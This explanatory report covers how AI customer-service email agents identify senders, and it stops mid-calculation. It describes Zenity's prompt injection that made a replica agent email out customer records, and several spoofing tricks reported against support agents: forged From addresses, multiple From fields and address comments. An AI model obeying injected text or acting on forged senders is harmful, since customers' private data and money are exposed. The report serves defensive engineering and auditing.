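# Name matching, forged senders and identity verification in AI customer-service agents

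## How an email agent decides which customer is writing

An AI customer-service agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind modern chatbots, to read customers' messages and act on them. It may look up an order, pass a complaint to the right department or send a reply, often with no employee involved. A company can connect the agent to an email inbox so that it runs whenever a message arrives. Before the agent can do much with a message, it has to work out which customer the message concerns, usually from details in the message such as a name, an address or an order number.

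Anyone can type a customer's name, and a sender can forge several other details too. Matching the name to a customer record therefore doesn't establish who sent the email. Identity verification means confirming that the writer is the customer before the agent discloses or changes anything. Banks and call centres had this problem long before language models. Agents make it more serious because software handles everything from reading the email to acting on it, sometimes within seconds, with no clerk to notice an odd request.

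### The McKinsey agent and Zenity's replica

The consulting firm McKinsey & Company built one such agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building AI agents without writing code. The agent became public in October 2024 through a keynote in London and a Microsoft blog post, *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before*. The post describes a pilot to speed up client onboarding, which Microsoft says showed that the agent could cut lead time by 90 per cent and administrative work by 30 per cent.

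The keynote demonstration began with a client's email. According to ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview*, the agent extracts the client's name, company, proposal and timeframe, compares them with the client's sector and with similar engagements, and emails the details to the most relevant expert in the firm. If the agent has trouble with a step, it hands the matter to a human. Computing's *Microsoft showcases virtual employees as it opens AI tour* adds that the agent replies to messages and checks whether the people writing have been in touch before. Neither report mentions a check that the email came from the client it names, though McKinsey may have had one that the keynote left out. The handover to a human would not catch an impostor who gives a real client's name, because the agent would have no trouble with any step.

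The security firm Zenity took Microsoft's video of the agent as its model, called it a customer-service agent and built a simplified replica. Zenity sells protection for Copilot Studio agents, so it gains when such agents look dangerous. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) admits to an instinctive suspicion of reports by security researchers, but took this one seriously because Microsoft's security response team had done so. No real customers were at risk, since Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that Zenity connected the replica to a sandbox, a test copy of a customer database. For the replica's inner workings, the source is Zenity's own account. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a message passes through these steps:

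1. An email arrives in the inbox to which customers send their requests, and its arrival starts the agent.
2. The agent analyses the request and works out which customer account it comes from.
3. It searches a knowledge source, meaning a document, table or database that it can consult, for the support representative responsible for that account.
4. It makes a tool call, a request by the language model that other software carry out an action. Here the call fetches customer records from Salesforce, a system in which companies keep customer data.
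5. It emails the representative about the request and adds the background from those records.

The agent chooses an account in the second step, and everything after that depends on its choice. Zenity does not specify which details of the request the agent uses for this, but they could be a company name, the sender's address or a signature.

The pattern is general. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings autonomous agents to Dynamics 365 and Copilot Studio* (2024) gives the example of an agent that reads incoming emails, pulls out names, relates them to company data and writes to the right team members. In a reference design from Microsoft's *Streamline customer service with a customer support assistance agent*, an email to the support address can also start the agent.

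### Identification, authentication and authorisation

An identity claim is anything in a message that indicates who wrote it. Identification means finding the customer record the claim refers to. A glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines identification as discovering who someone is "from the entire collection of similar persons or items".

Authentication means establishing that the person writing is the customer they claim to be. Under NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, people authenticate by proving that they possess and control something already bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated person may see or do.

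The meaning of "identification" varies, even within NIST. One of the definitions NIST collects uses the word for verifying a user's identity, which this report calls authentication. If a specification says that an agent "identifies the customer", an auditor should therefore ask whether it performs identification or authentication.

The lookup in an agent like Zenity's identifies a customer but does not authenticate the sender. If a stranger's message matches a real customer's email in every detail the agent reads, the lookup returns the same record for both. Authentication would have to distinguish the two senders, which the lookup cannot do because it receives the same input from each. More accurate matching would not change this, because even a lookup that always found the right record would find it for an impostor.

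NIST reserves the word "identifier" for data that belongs to only one entity in a given context. A customer number can meet that standard and a personal name cannot, so the number is a better way to identify a customer. But it does not prove that the sender is that customer, because the sender may have copied it from an invoice.

Here, Copilot Studio authenticates the maker, the person who built the agent. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the triggers that start an agent can use only the maker's credentials, and an agent that runs without human input must also use them for its actions. A query to the customer database therefore runs with the maker's permissions, whoever sent the email. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning that makers see before they publish, which says that unauthorised people may gain access to data and systems.

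Microsoft has begun to loosen the rule. According to a notice republished by itelio, a preview starting on 30 July 2026 lets triggers run on the credentials of end users with whom the maker shares the agent. That could limit what an agent does on an employee's behalf. A member of the public who writes to a support inbox would not normally be such a user, and their email carries no credentials.

### The Maria Lopez message

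In a hypothetical case, a supplier has a customer called Maria Lopez. Her record holds an email address, a phone number, her past orders and the bank account that receives her refunds. The supplier's support inbox receives an email signed "Maria Lopez". The writer mentions a recent order, says she has changed banks and asks for future refunds to go to a new account.

She may have written the email, since people do change banks. But someone who has seen one of her invoices could have sent exactly the same words. In either case, an agent built like Zenity's would find her account, look up her representative, fetch her records and forward the request with her order history attached. The representative might well take the accurate history as support for the unverified request.

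The message can carry several identity claims, and the sender has a hand in all of them.

| Identity claim | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Free text that an email program shows beside the sender's address | The sender, who can enter any name |
| From address | The author address in the message header | The sender's software fills it in; the owner of the domain, the part after the @ sign, can help receiving servers to detect forgeries |
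| Reply address | The address to which answers should go, if the sender sets one | The sender, who can enter any mailbox |
| Signature | The name and contact details at the end of the text | The sender |
| Account details in the body | A customer number, an order number or a similar fact | The sender types them; their worth depends on who else knows them |

Established products use different headers to identify the author, so the same email can be attributed to one customer in Zendesk and another in SAP Service Cloud. Zendesk, a maker of help-desk software, uses the reply address instead of the From address when there is one. It cites the email standard, though the passage it quotes covers where replies should go, not who wrote the message. SAP's *Reply-To header is not used for sender determination in inbound emails* sets out the opposite rule for SAP Service Cloud, which uses the From address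 and ignores the reply address. This rule can misidentify honest customers. When a company's mail passes through a relay that puts its own address in the From field, the software treats the relay as the sender.

Both products use only the headers to identify who is writing. Zendesk never uses the body of the email for this, and companies that use Zendesk cannot change that rule. A language model receives headers and body together as text and, unless its makers prevent it, can take a name from any part. Replacing help-desk software with an agent can therefore give an impostor more ways to pass for a customer.

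The agent also receives the email headers without any indication of whether they passed checks. Microsoft's *Office 365 Outlook* lists the fields its email trigger provides, including the From and reply addresses, the subject, the body and the time of receipt. No field gives the result of the mail server's checks on the sender's domain. The From field is described as "the mailbox owner and sender of the message", which is true only if nobody has forged it.

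An account detail in the body of an email can be enough to open a record, as in Microsoft's training exercise for developers, *Autonomous Support Agent*. The developer builds an agent that reacts to any email with "Support" in the subject line. If the text contains a ticket number, the agent fetches that ticket with the maker's credentials and replies to the From address, without checking that the sender is the person who opened the ticket. The exercise is a 20-minute lesson on test data, and it ends with advice to configure appropriate authentication, but the steps don't include doing so.

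### What a mistaken identity can cost

If the agent mistakes an impostor or someone with the same name for Maria Lopez, the mildest result is that it sends the case to the wrong employee. Her representative may then spend time on a stranger's message, and her details may reach an employee who doesn't need them. A colleague who reads the case closely can often correct the mistake.

An email agent may send a customer's private data to an impostor, and the company cannot recall the email once it is sent. Whether this happens depends on how the agent chooses the customer record and where it sends the reply. Suppose an impostor writes from an ordinary mailbox and signs with the name of a customer, Lopez. If the agent finds Lopez's record through the signature and replies to the address the message came from, the impostor receives her data. If the impostor instead forges Lopez's address in the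 From field, a reply to that address goes to Lopez and may alert her. The impostor can still receive the reply by setting a different reply address, if the agent uses it.

The Lopez message could cause the remaining harm, a change to the account. The impostor doesn't need a reply. Once the new bank details are on the record, the supplier's next refund goes to the wrong person, and Lopez may not notice until the money fails to arrive. The tools that Zenity Labs names for its replica can read records and send emails, but they can't edit records. An agent with only these tools can still contribute to the fraud by forwarding the request to a representative who makes the change by hand.

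### Impersonation and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a message that the model treats as instructions from its operator. In the second part of *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs also used it to make its replica agent email out dozens of customer records and its whole knowledge source of about ten rows. Such attacks matter more for agents than for programs that only summarise, because an injection against an agent can trigger an action, as Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) explains.

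In an impersonation such as the Lopez message, the agent follows its instructions and is wrong only about who is writing. Prompt injection instead makes the agent depart from its instructions, and the attacker doesn't need to pose as a particular customer.

Injection and impersonation therefore need different defences. Microsoft fixed the reported injections in April 2025, and Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter that detects hostile instructions. Zenity expects other wordings to get past it. Even a perfect filter of that kind would let the Lopez message through, because the message contains only a request that a real customer might make. Authentication does not prevent injection, because a customer who has proved her identity can still send, or unknowingly forward, hostile instructions.

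Zenity also advises makers to define exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. Such a list would shut out many strangers and suits an inbox that serves a few known business partners, but it works less well for a public support address, where new customers write from addresses the company has never seen. Because a sender can forge the From address, the list protects the agent only to the extent that the company can detect forgeries.

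## Checking whether the sender's address is genuine

An agent that finds customers by their email address depends on the From address being genuine, but email doesn't verify that address by default. The original specification of the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which mail servers use to pass messages to one another, included no way to authenticate a sender. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) explains that any computer on the internet could therefore send email in someone else's name. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving server detect many of these forgeries.

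### Two sender addresses

Each email has two sender addresses. The sending server first gives the envelope sender, an address that recipients rarely see and that other servers use to report delivery errors. It then transmits the message itself, whose header contains the From address that email programs display. SMTP does not require the two addresses to match, and whoever runs the sending server can write anything in either.

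A receiving server can't refuse every message whose From address and envelope sender differ. A shop may pay a mailing company to send its newsletter, so that the From address belongs to the shop and the envelope sender to the mailing company. Forwarding, aliases and subscriptions also produce mismatches, according to *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

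The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks whether the server delivering a message is authorised to send mail for the envelope sender's domain. The domain's owner publishes a list of authorised servers in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. When a message arrives, the receiving server fetches that list and looks for the delivering server's network address. SPF does not check the From address, so an impostor can pass using their own domain and still put a customer's address in the From field.

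With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the header with a private key and names a signing domain in the signature. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the domain's key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since. But any domain can sign any message. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, points out that an attacker can forge the From address and add a valid signature from the attacker's own domain.

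DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, connects these two checks to the From address. The current standard is RFC 9989, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in May 2026 to replace RFC 7489 of 2015. Its editors are Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. A receiving server that follows it works through these steps:

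1. It takes the domain from the From address.
2. It searches DNS for a DMARC record, first under that domain and then under the domains above it. If it finds none, DMARC does not apply and the result is "none".
3. It runs SPF on the envelope sender and verifies every DKIM signature, and it notes which domain each successful check was about.
4. It compares each of those domains with the domain in the From address.
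5. If at least one of them aligns with the From domain, the message passes. Otherwise it fails.

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that they share an organisational domain, which is roughly the domain that the organisation registered. In relaxed mode, a signature from foo.example.com aligns with a From address at news.example.com because both fall under example.com. A signature from foo.example.net does not align with that address in either mode.

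The domain's owner also uses the DMARC record to tell receivers how to treat messages that fail. The owner can ask them to refuse the message ("reject"), ask them to treat it as suspicious ("quarantine"), or express no preference ("none"). Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the policy is "reject", since genuine mail sometimes fails. A message that failed DMARC can therefore still arrive in a support inbox.

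### A forged message and a forwarded one

Suppose Maria Lopez, the customer in the earlier example, writes from maria@lopez.example. Her company's domain has a DMARC record, and its server signs outgoing mail. An impostor who owns impostor.example sends the supplier a message with her address in the From field. The envelope and signature use the impostor's domain, so SPF and DKIM both pass. DMARC fails because neither check verified lopez.example, the domain in the From field.

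Lopez then sends a genuine message to an address that the supplier used before it changed its name, and a hosting company forwards the message to the support inbox. SPF fails this time because the delivering server belongs to the hosting company and lopez.example doesn't list it. The DKIM signature still verifies because the hosting company changed nothing that the signature covers. The signing domain, lopez.example, matches the domain in the From address, so DMARC passes.

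| | Forged message | Genuine message, forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| From address | maria@lopez.example | maria@lopez.example |
| Envelope sender's domain | impostor.example | lopez.example |
| Delivering server | The impostor's | The hosting company's |
| SPF | Pass, for impostor.example | Fail |
| DKIM | Pass, for impostor.example | Pass, for lopez.example |
| Aligned with the From domain | Neither | DKIM |
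| DMARC | **Fail** | **Pass** |

If a log recorded only the SPF and DKIM results, without the domains, the forgery would look better than the genuine message. If an agent relies on "SPF pass" or "DKIM pass" alone, an auditor should treat its sender check as missing.

Forwarding can also make an honest sender's message fail DMARC. Lopez's forwarded message would fail if her company used SPF without DKIM. A mailing list can also break the DKIM signature by adding a footer. Many lists avoid the failure by putting their own address in the From field, but then the agent sees the list's address instead of the customer's. Engineers have spent a decade on ways to carry the original authentication results through a forwarding server, including a protocol called Authenticated Received Chain, but Herr and Levine report that none is widely used.

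### How many domains enforce DMARC

A domain enforces DMARC if its policy is for receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. For *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026), Länge, Ballreich and colleagues scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains daily from April to December 2025. On the first day, 55.0 per cent had a valid DMARC record. Of those, 47.0 per cent (about 26 per cent of the sample) had a policy of quarantine or rejection for all failing mail, including mail from subdomains. The share with any DMARC record, valid or not, rose from 55.6 to 58.4 per cent over the eight months.

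Two counts from the summer of 2026 give different rates of enforcement. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found 458,467 domains with a record in a snapshot of the top million from 18 July, and 46.9 per cent of those enforced it. The most common record, identical across 58,064 domains, had a policy of "none" and no address for reports. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports a scan of a smaller set of popular domains on 14 August. Of these, 58.1 per cent had a record, and 64.0 per cent of the records asked for quarantine or rejection. That is about 37 per cent of all the domains scanned. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Länge and colleagues don't count a domain as protected if its subdomains are open to forgery or its policy covers only some messages, and Chenard doesn't mention excluding such domains.

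For a support agent, whether a domain has a DMARC record matters more than whether its owner enforces it. A receiving server can determine a pass or fail even when the policy is "none", so the company running the agent can refuse to open a customer's record after a fail, even though the domain's owner requested no action. If a domain has no DMARC record, as with about two in five in these samples, forged and genuine messages both produce the result "none". The server can still look for a valid signature from the From domain. A valid signature would be good evidence that the domain is genuine, but its absence would show little, because some domains don't sign their mail.

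The samples consist of popular websites, whose domains may differ a lot from those of a company's customers. A company can get its own figures by recording the DMARC results of mail reaching its support inbox for a few weeks before it sets any rules.

### What a pass leaves unproved

A DMARC pass, in Herr and Levine's words, "indicates only that the use of the Author Domain has been validated", meaning the domain in the From address. DMARC doesn't check the part before the @ sign, which distinguishes Maria Lopez from everyone else at her company, so recipients must rely on the sender's email provider to stop one user from writing another user's address. In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested this at eight providers and got all except Outlook.com to send a message that showed another user's address and carried the provider's own signature.

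DMARC also does not check the display name. An impostor can open a mailbox at any provider, enter "Maria Lopez" as the display name and send a message that passes DMARC, because the provider authorised the use of its domain. An agent that combines the display name with the pass result would be relying on a name that nobody has verified.

The same gap exists for a lookalike domain, one that an impostor registers because it resembles the customer's. The owner of lopez-orders.example can publish an SPF list, sign messages and add a DMARC record like anyone else, so its mail passes every check even though the domain isn't the customer's. Some lookalikes use letters from other alphabets. Shen and colleagues sent a message from a domain whose first letter resembled a "p", and iCloud's web page showed the address as one at paypal.com. They found that ten email services displayed such domains and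 that only one, the Chinese provider Coremail, had fixed the problem, by adding spaces around the foreign characters. People and language models may confuse the two letters, but software that compares addresses character by character will not, because a computer stores them as different characters.

A message from a new free-mail account is harder to judge because it may well be genuine. Customers lose passwords, leave jobs and write from private addresses. If the new account is a Gmail address, a DMARC pass shows that Gmail authorised the use of its domain, but the email standards cannot connect the account to Lopez. The supplier's own records might, if she had given that address before.

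The owner of a domain can also accidentally allow strangers to send mail in its name. Some owners publish SPF lists so broad that they cover servers other organisations use. Under relaxed alignment, anyone who controls the DNS entries of one subdomain, such as a contractor running an events site, can send mail that passes as coming from the company's main domain. Herr and Levine advise owners to be careful about delegating subdomains and to consider strict alignment, but the supplier cannot make that choice for its customers.

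The most serious case for an email agent is a compromised mailbox, one that an impostor has broken into. The impostor's message leaves from Lopez's own account through her company's server, which signs it as usual. SPF, DKIM and DMARC pass, and the address matches her record exactly. The agent's reply goes to the same mailbox, where the impostor can read it and delete it before she notices. Checking the sender's address can't expose this fraud because the address is genuine, and a confirmation code sent to that mailbox wouldn't help either. The company running the agent needs a check that doesn't depend on the mailbox, such as a call to a phone number already on file.

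### The spoofing studies of 2020

The worked examples assume that every program involved reads a message in the same way. Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that this assumption often failed. They found 18 types of attack, and each of the 10 email providers and 19 email programs they tested was vulnerable to at least one, even though the impersonated domains had configured SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly.

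The attacks worked because different components interpreted the same message differently. In some attacks, the inconsistency was inside the receiving server. For example, its SPF component verified one identity, but its DMARC component assumed the result applied to another. Six of the 10 providers had this type of fault. In other attacks, the server verified one address and the email program displayed another, because the two had different rules for interpreting an unusual From field.

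Other attacks reused a genuine signed message. DKIM allows a sender to leave parts of the header, and in some cases the end of the body, outside the signature. An attacker could take a signed message from a well-known company, add text in the unsigned parts and send it on with the signature still valid. The email program might then show only the added text. An agent could face a similar problem if it reads text that the signature doesn't cover.

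Shen and colleagues extended the tests to 30 email services and 23 email programs. They described 14 attacks, nine of them new, and found every service and program vulnerable to some of them. Vendors had already fixed most of the single attacks that could defeat all three standards, so the team combined weaknesses from different providers. In one combination, Yahoo let an account holder send a message with two From fields, and iCloud verified one but displayed the other. In another, Alibaba Cloud added its own signature to forwarded messages without checking them, which gave a forgery a valid signature. Three years later, *Forward Pass* examined forwarding in more detail across 16 email providers and four mailing-list services. Its tests delivered messages with forged addresses, including one at the US State Department, past the existing protections.

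Some of these flaws have been fixed. Google soon fixed two of the attacks that Chen and colleagues reported, and Zoho changed its servers. Apple fixed faults in iCloud that Shen and colleagues had found. The new DMARC standard also removes one source of confusion by relying only on SPF's check of the envelope sender, whereas RFC 7489 sometimes allowed a different identity. But Microsoft dismissed Chen and colleagues' report, saying the attacks relied on deceiving people, and Yahoo told Shen and colleagues that the vulnerability posed no immediate risk.

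Differences in how mail systems read the From field were still causing problems in October 2025. The CERT Coordination Center's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025) warns that a sender can put several addresses in the field so that a message passes the checks on one and appears to come from another. Two researchers at PayPal had reported the problem. Of the 56 vendors in the notice, Microsoft is listed as affected, seven as not affected and 48 as unknown, including Google, which said it was planning changes. A company should therefore not assume that its mail provider has dealt with the problem.

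### Sender faults in AI support agents

The 2020 studies mostly concerned what a person sees in an email program. With a support agent, more programs read the sender's address, including those that look up the account and send the reply. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the faults De Ceukelaire found when testing such agents. Both write for Intigriti, a company whose programmes let firms pay outsiders for reporting security faults. The research earned more than $50,000 in such payments within a few weekends. The article names few of the firms and doesn't count the agents on which the attacks failed, so it cannot show how common the faults are.

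The simplest fault was an unverified From address. One chatbot let customers continue a conversation by email and accepted a forged From address as proof that the customer was writing. De Ceukelaire used this to make the chatbot send the customer a phishing message from the company's real support address. GitLab's security notice *GHSA-4cm8-xpfv-jv6f* (2026) describes the same weakness in the AI assistant ZeptoClaw, which compared the From address with a list of approved senders but did not check whether the address was genuine.

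A reply to a forged From address normally goes to the real customer. But some agents also replied to everyone copied on the incoming message, so an attacker who had copied their own address also received the customer's confidential data.

In another case the company did check the sender, but the check and the account lookup used different addresses. The message contained more than one From address. The mail system's check passed for a domain the attacker controlled, while the agent used the victim's address to look up the account. The reply then went to the attacker's address in the Sender field, which is meant to name whoever sends a message on the author's behalf. *FakeBehalf*, a study of the Sender field, found that the standards do not validate it and that messages with a forged Sender reached the inbox at every provider tested.

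SPF validates the envelope sender, while DKIM validates the domain named in the signature, which may match the envelope sender, the From address or neither. In Intigriti's explanation of this case, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire wrongly write that both validate the envelope sender. They also describe SPF as running on the first From address, although SPF never reads the From field. SPF presumably passed because the envelope sender was in the attacker's domain. Under Herr and Levine's standard, a From field with several domains should not produce an ordinary DMARC pass. The server normally stops DMARC validation there, or it can check every domain and apply the strictest policy among those that fail. The fault arises when software treats an SPF pass as proof of the From address, which alignment is meant to prevent.

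Automatic replies create a different problem, because the email comes from the customer's real account. An attacker forges the support address and emails the customer. If she has an out-of-office message set, her mail server sends a reply containing the attacker's subject line to the real support inbox. The reply can carry a valid signature and pass DMARC, and the agent may mistake the subject line for the customer's instruction. The company's software can discard automatic replies before the language model reads them, since most carry a header that identifies them. The company can also publish a "reject" policy for its support domain, which gives customers' mail servers grounds to refuse the forged message.

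De Ceukelaire exploited another fault that required no forgery. An email address may contain a comment in parentheses, which mail servers ignore when they deliver a message. He wrote from his own mailbox and put the victim's address inside such a comment. The agent's software copied the whole string into a request to the customer database, and the database software extracted the victim's address from it, so he received the victim's profile even though he had authenticated as himself. Comments also helped him evade a limit on guesses at one-time codes, because the agent counted each variant as a new address.

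### Rules for the receiving side

A company can prevent most of these faults without waiting for its customers or their providers to change anything. It should start by trusting only the results that its own mail server adds. The server can record them in a header called Authentication-Results, as Herr and Levine recommend for messages that fail DMARC but still reach the inbox. Because a sender can forge this header, as Chen and colleagues warn, the mail server should remove any incoming copy labelled as its own, and the agent's software should read only the one the server then adds. It is safer still to deliver the results separately from the message, if the mail system can do so.

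All mail must pass through the server that checks it. InfoGuard's *Email Spoofing* describes a common mistake in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Some companies put another provider's filter in front of it but leave the direct route open, so senders can bypass the filter. In June 2026 InfoGuard reported that, without further configuration, mail sent by the direct route goes straight to the inbox. Microsoft recommends a DMARC policy of "reject", a strict SPF policy and correct settings for any outside mail service. The DMARC and SPF policies protect against forgeries of the company's own domain. To protect against forged customer addresses, the company has to close the direct route or check the mail that arrives through it.

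The agent's software should treat the From address as genuine only after a DMARC pass for that exact domain. A fail, a "none" and an error in the DNS lookup all leave the address unverified. Some unverified messages will be from real customers, like Lopez's forwarded email if her company didn't sign its mail. The agent can still answer general questions about opening hours or prices, but it should ask for other proof before it opens a customer's record. Microsoft's email trigger has no field for DMARC results, so the maker has to obtain them separately or divert unverified mail before it can start the agent.

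The software should also accept a sender only if the message has exactly one From field with exactly one address, so that it does not have to guess who sent an ambiguous message. According to Herr and Levine, most messages with several From addresses are abusive or unwanted, but the provider Mail.ru told Chen and colleagues that it could not block all messages with unusual headers because too many were genuine. A support inbox receives far less mail than a public provider, so the software can pass the unusual messages to an employee. The agent should not reply to ask who is writing, because it would have to choose which address to reply to.

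Finally, the software should read the address once and use the address that passed DMARC to search for the customer, count failed attempts and send the reply. Where possible, it should take that address from the mail server's own result, because a second program that tries to clean up the address can introduce new disagreements, as Chen and colleagues found with some email systems. The software should pass the address to the customer database as a single value, so that no part of it can act as a second search term. When it answers with customer data, it should ignore the reply address, the Sender field and any copied recipients, so a customer who wants a colleague to see the answer will have to forward it.

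## Matching the message to a customer record

A mail server can confirm that a message came from lopez.example, but the agent still has to find the right customer record. It may search by name, especially when a customer writes from an address new to the company. Because people share names, it can pick the wrong customer. Better matching makes this mistake less likely, but it can't stop someone from impersonating a customer.

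### Exact, approximate and embedding search

Exact matching accepts a record only if its name is identical to the name in the message. The rule is easy to audit but fails on small differences. The Statistical Society of Canada notes that one miscoded value can break a link even when all the other evidence for the link is perfect.

Name matching often fails for people with two surnames. In interviews for *Experiences of Latinos with limited English proficiency with patient registration systems*, patients said clinic staff could not find their records because some listed only one of their surnames. One patient received another person's file, and nobody noticed until the patient saw the wrong date of birth.

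Approximate string matching, also called fuzzy matching, tolerates such differences by scoring how alike two spellings are. One common method counts the single-character changes that turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1. The software accepts any score above a threshold. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025), for instance, used a threshold of 0.8 to compare the names of people quoted in news stories. With that threshold, a search for the customer Maria Lopez would give these results:

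| Name in the message | Changes needed | Similarity | Accepted at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopes | 1 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Mario Lopez | 1 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Maria Perez | 3 | 0.73 | No |
| Maria Lopez Garcia | 7 | 0.61 | No |

The search gives "Maria Lopes" and "Mario Lopez" the same score against the record for Maria Lopez, although the first is probably a typing error and the second is probably someone else. It rejects the customer if she signs with both her surnames. A threshold of 0.6 would accept that signature, but it would also accept "Maria Perez".

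In embedding search, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then finds the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This works well when a customer asks for her "money back" and the relevant document says "refund". But a personal name has little meaning of that kind, and two names with similar embeddings may belong to unrelated people. The journalism study used embeddings to compare statements and job titles, but string matching to compare names.

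### Why a search needs a "no match" result

An embedding search normally returns its nearest results even when none of them is close. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* explains that a query always returns the number of results requested, as long as the index holds enough documents. A traditional full-text search returns nothing if the index doesn't contain the term.

If the supplier's customer list is in an embedding index and the agent uses the top result, a search for an invented name will return a real customer. An impostor therefore wouldn't need to know who the supplier's customers are. An auditor can test for this fault by sending a message signed with a name that isn't on the list.

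The remedy is to set a minimum score. The software discards any result below it and reports "no match". Microsoft offers such a threshold as a preview feature. According to Cloudflare's documentation for its own search product, a higher threshold returns only very similar texts, while a lower one returns more results with less precision. The scores may also be close together. In a sample response in Microsoft's documentation, three products score 0.800, 0.789 and 0.787. A company therefore has to set the threshold by testing it on its own list, with both real and invented names.

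Microsoft suggests combining embedding search with full-text search to reduce irrelevant results, but warns that a minimum score cutoff works poorly on the combined ranking. For customer names, it is simpler to search the name field directly and keep embeddings for product manuals and help pages.

### Fellegi and Sunter's likelihood ratio

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records in two files describe the same person. For a support agent, the incoming message serves as one file and the customer list as the other. Fellegi and Sunter set out a mathematical theory of record linkage in *Theory for Record Linkage* in 1969, when statistical offices were beginning to merge large files by computer. Researchers still test methods of this kind, as in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, which covers four databases.

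The software compares the two records field by field and notes the pattern, such as "name agrees, postcode agrees, phone number missing". Two probabilities determine how strong the evidence is:

- m is the probability of seeing that pattern if the records describe the same person.
- u is the probability of seeing it if they describe different people.

The likelihood ratio is m divided by u. A ratio of 100 means that the pattern is 100 times as likely for the same person as for two different people. A ratio of 1 means that the pattern is equally likely in both cases, so the company learns nothing from it.

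For a name, the ratio depends on how common the name is. Suppose a share p of the people in each file have the name. If two records describe the same person, the chance that both show the name is about p. If they describe different people, the chance is about p times p. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a ratio of about 1/p, which is 500 for a name held by 1 person in 500 and 20,000 for a name held by 1 in 20,000.

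For each field, the software calculates a ratio: the probability of the observed agreement or disagreement if the two records refer to the same person, divided by its probability if they don't. A disagreement counts against a match, and it counts more if the field rarely contains errors. If a name is missing from either record, its ratio is 1, so it has no effect on the result. When errors and chance agreements in different fields are independent, the software can multiply the fields' ratios. Fellegi and Sunter add the logarithms of the ratios instead, which is equivalent.

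They then set two thresholds. The software links the records above the upper threshold, rejects the link below the lower one, and reports a "possible link" in between, which Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* explains as "don't know". The rates of false links and missed links that the user will tolerate determine the thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. This reduces the work of examining undecided pairs by hand, which they describe as expensive. A user who accepts more errors can eliminate the middle category.

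Multiplying the ratios for several fields assumes that the fields are independent, and some are not. In Fellegi's example, two records that agree on a female first name will usually agree on sex as well, so the second agreement adds almost no evidence. In a customer list, a father and son with the same first name may also share a surname, an address and a phone number. Multiplying the ratios for all of these would greatly overstate the evidence that they are one person.

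The theory also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the software. Fellegi and Sunter attribute faulty records to mistakes in reporting, coding, transcribing and keypunching. Their u is the probability that different people's records agree by accident, so it does not account for an impostor who deliberately makes them agree.

### Customers who share a name

Suppose the supplier has 200,000 customers and 1 in 20,000 is called Maria Lopez. The list contains about 10 records with that name. If each of these customers is equally likely to write, an agent that picks one of the records at random will be right about one time in ten.

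The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Before the comparison, the odds that any particular record belongs to the writer are about 1 to 200,000. A matching name multiplies those odds by 20,000, to about 1 to 10. The match rules out almost all the other customers, but the chosen record is still probably wrong.

*Matching identifiers in electronic health records* found that 16.49 to 40.66 per cent of records at several healthcare organisations had exactly the same first and last name as another person's record. When the date of birth also had to match, the range fell to 0.16 to 15.47 per cent. A Houston health system had 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia, of which 231 shared a birth date, according to *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018). Some of these were probably duplicate records of one patient.

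Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?* (2019) identifies the system as Harris Health and reports nearly 70,000 cases there in which two or more patients shared a first name, last name and birth date. A company's customer list may have more or fewer such matches, depending on its size and how common its customers' names are. Any company can count its own with a simple database query.

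*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* cites a case in which a man lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient awaiting surgery. A support agent could also confuse two customers with the same name, though the harm would more likely be sending one customer's order history to the other.

A single match can also be wrong. If the customer list contains one Maria Lopez and a different Maria Lopez writes to ask about becoming a customer, the search returns only the existing customer's record, with a perfect score.

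### An impostor who types the right name

An impostor who types a customer's name correctly produces the same match as the customer, so the likelihood ratio between customer and impostor is 1. The earlier ratio of 20,000 compared the customer with a random stranger, who would rarely share her name.

Sensitive requests are those that could harm the customer or the company if an impostor made them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that impostors make 1 in 20 of these requests and that every request carries the name of a real customer. Of 20,000 requests, 19,000 are genuine and 1,000 are from impostors. The name matches a customer record in every case, so 1 in 20 of the requests that pass the match is still from an impostor.

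Suppose the company adds a check that turns away 5 per cent of real customers (its false rejection rate) and lets through 1 per cent of impostors (its false acceptance rate).

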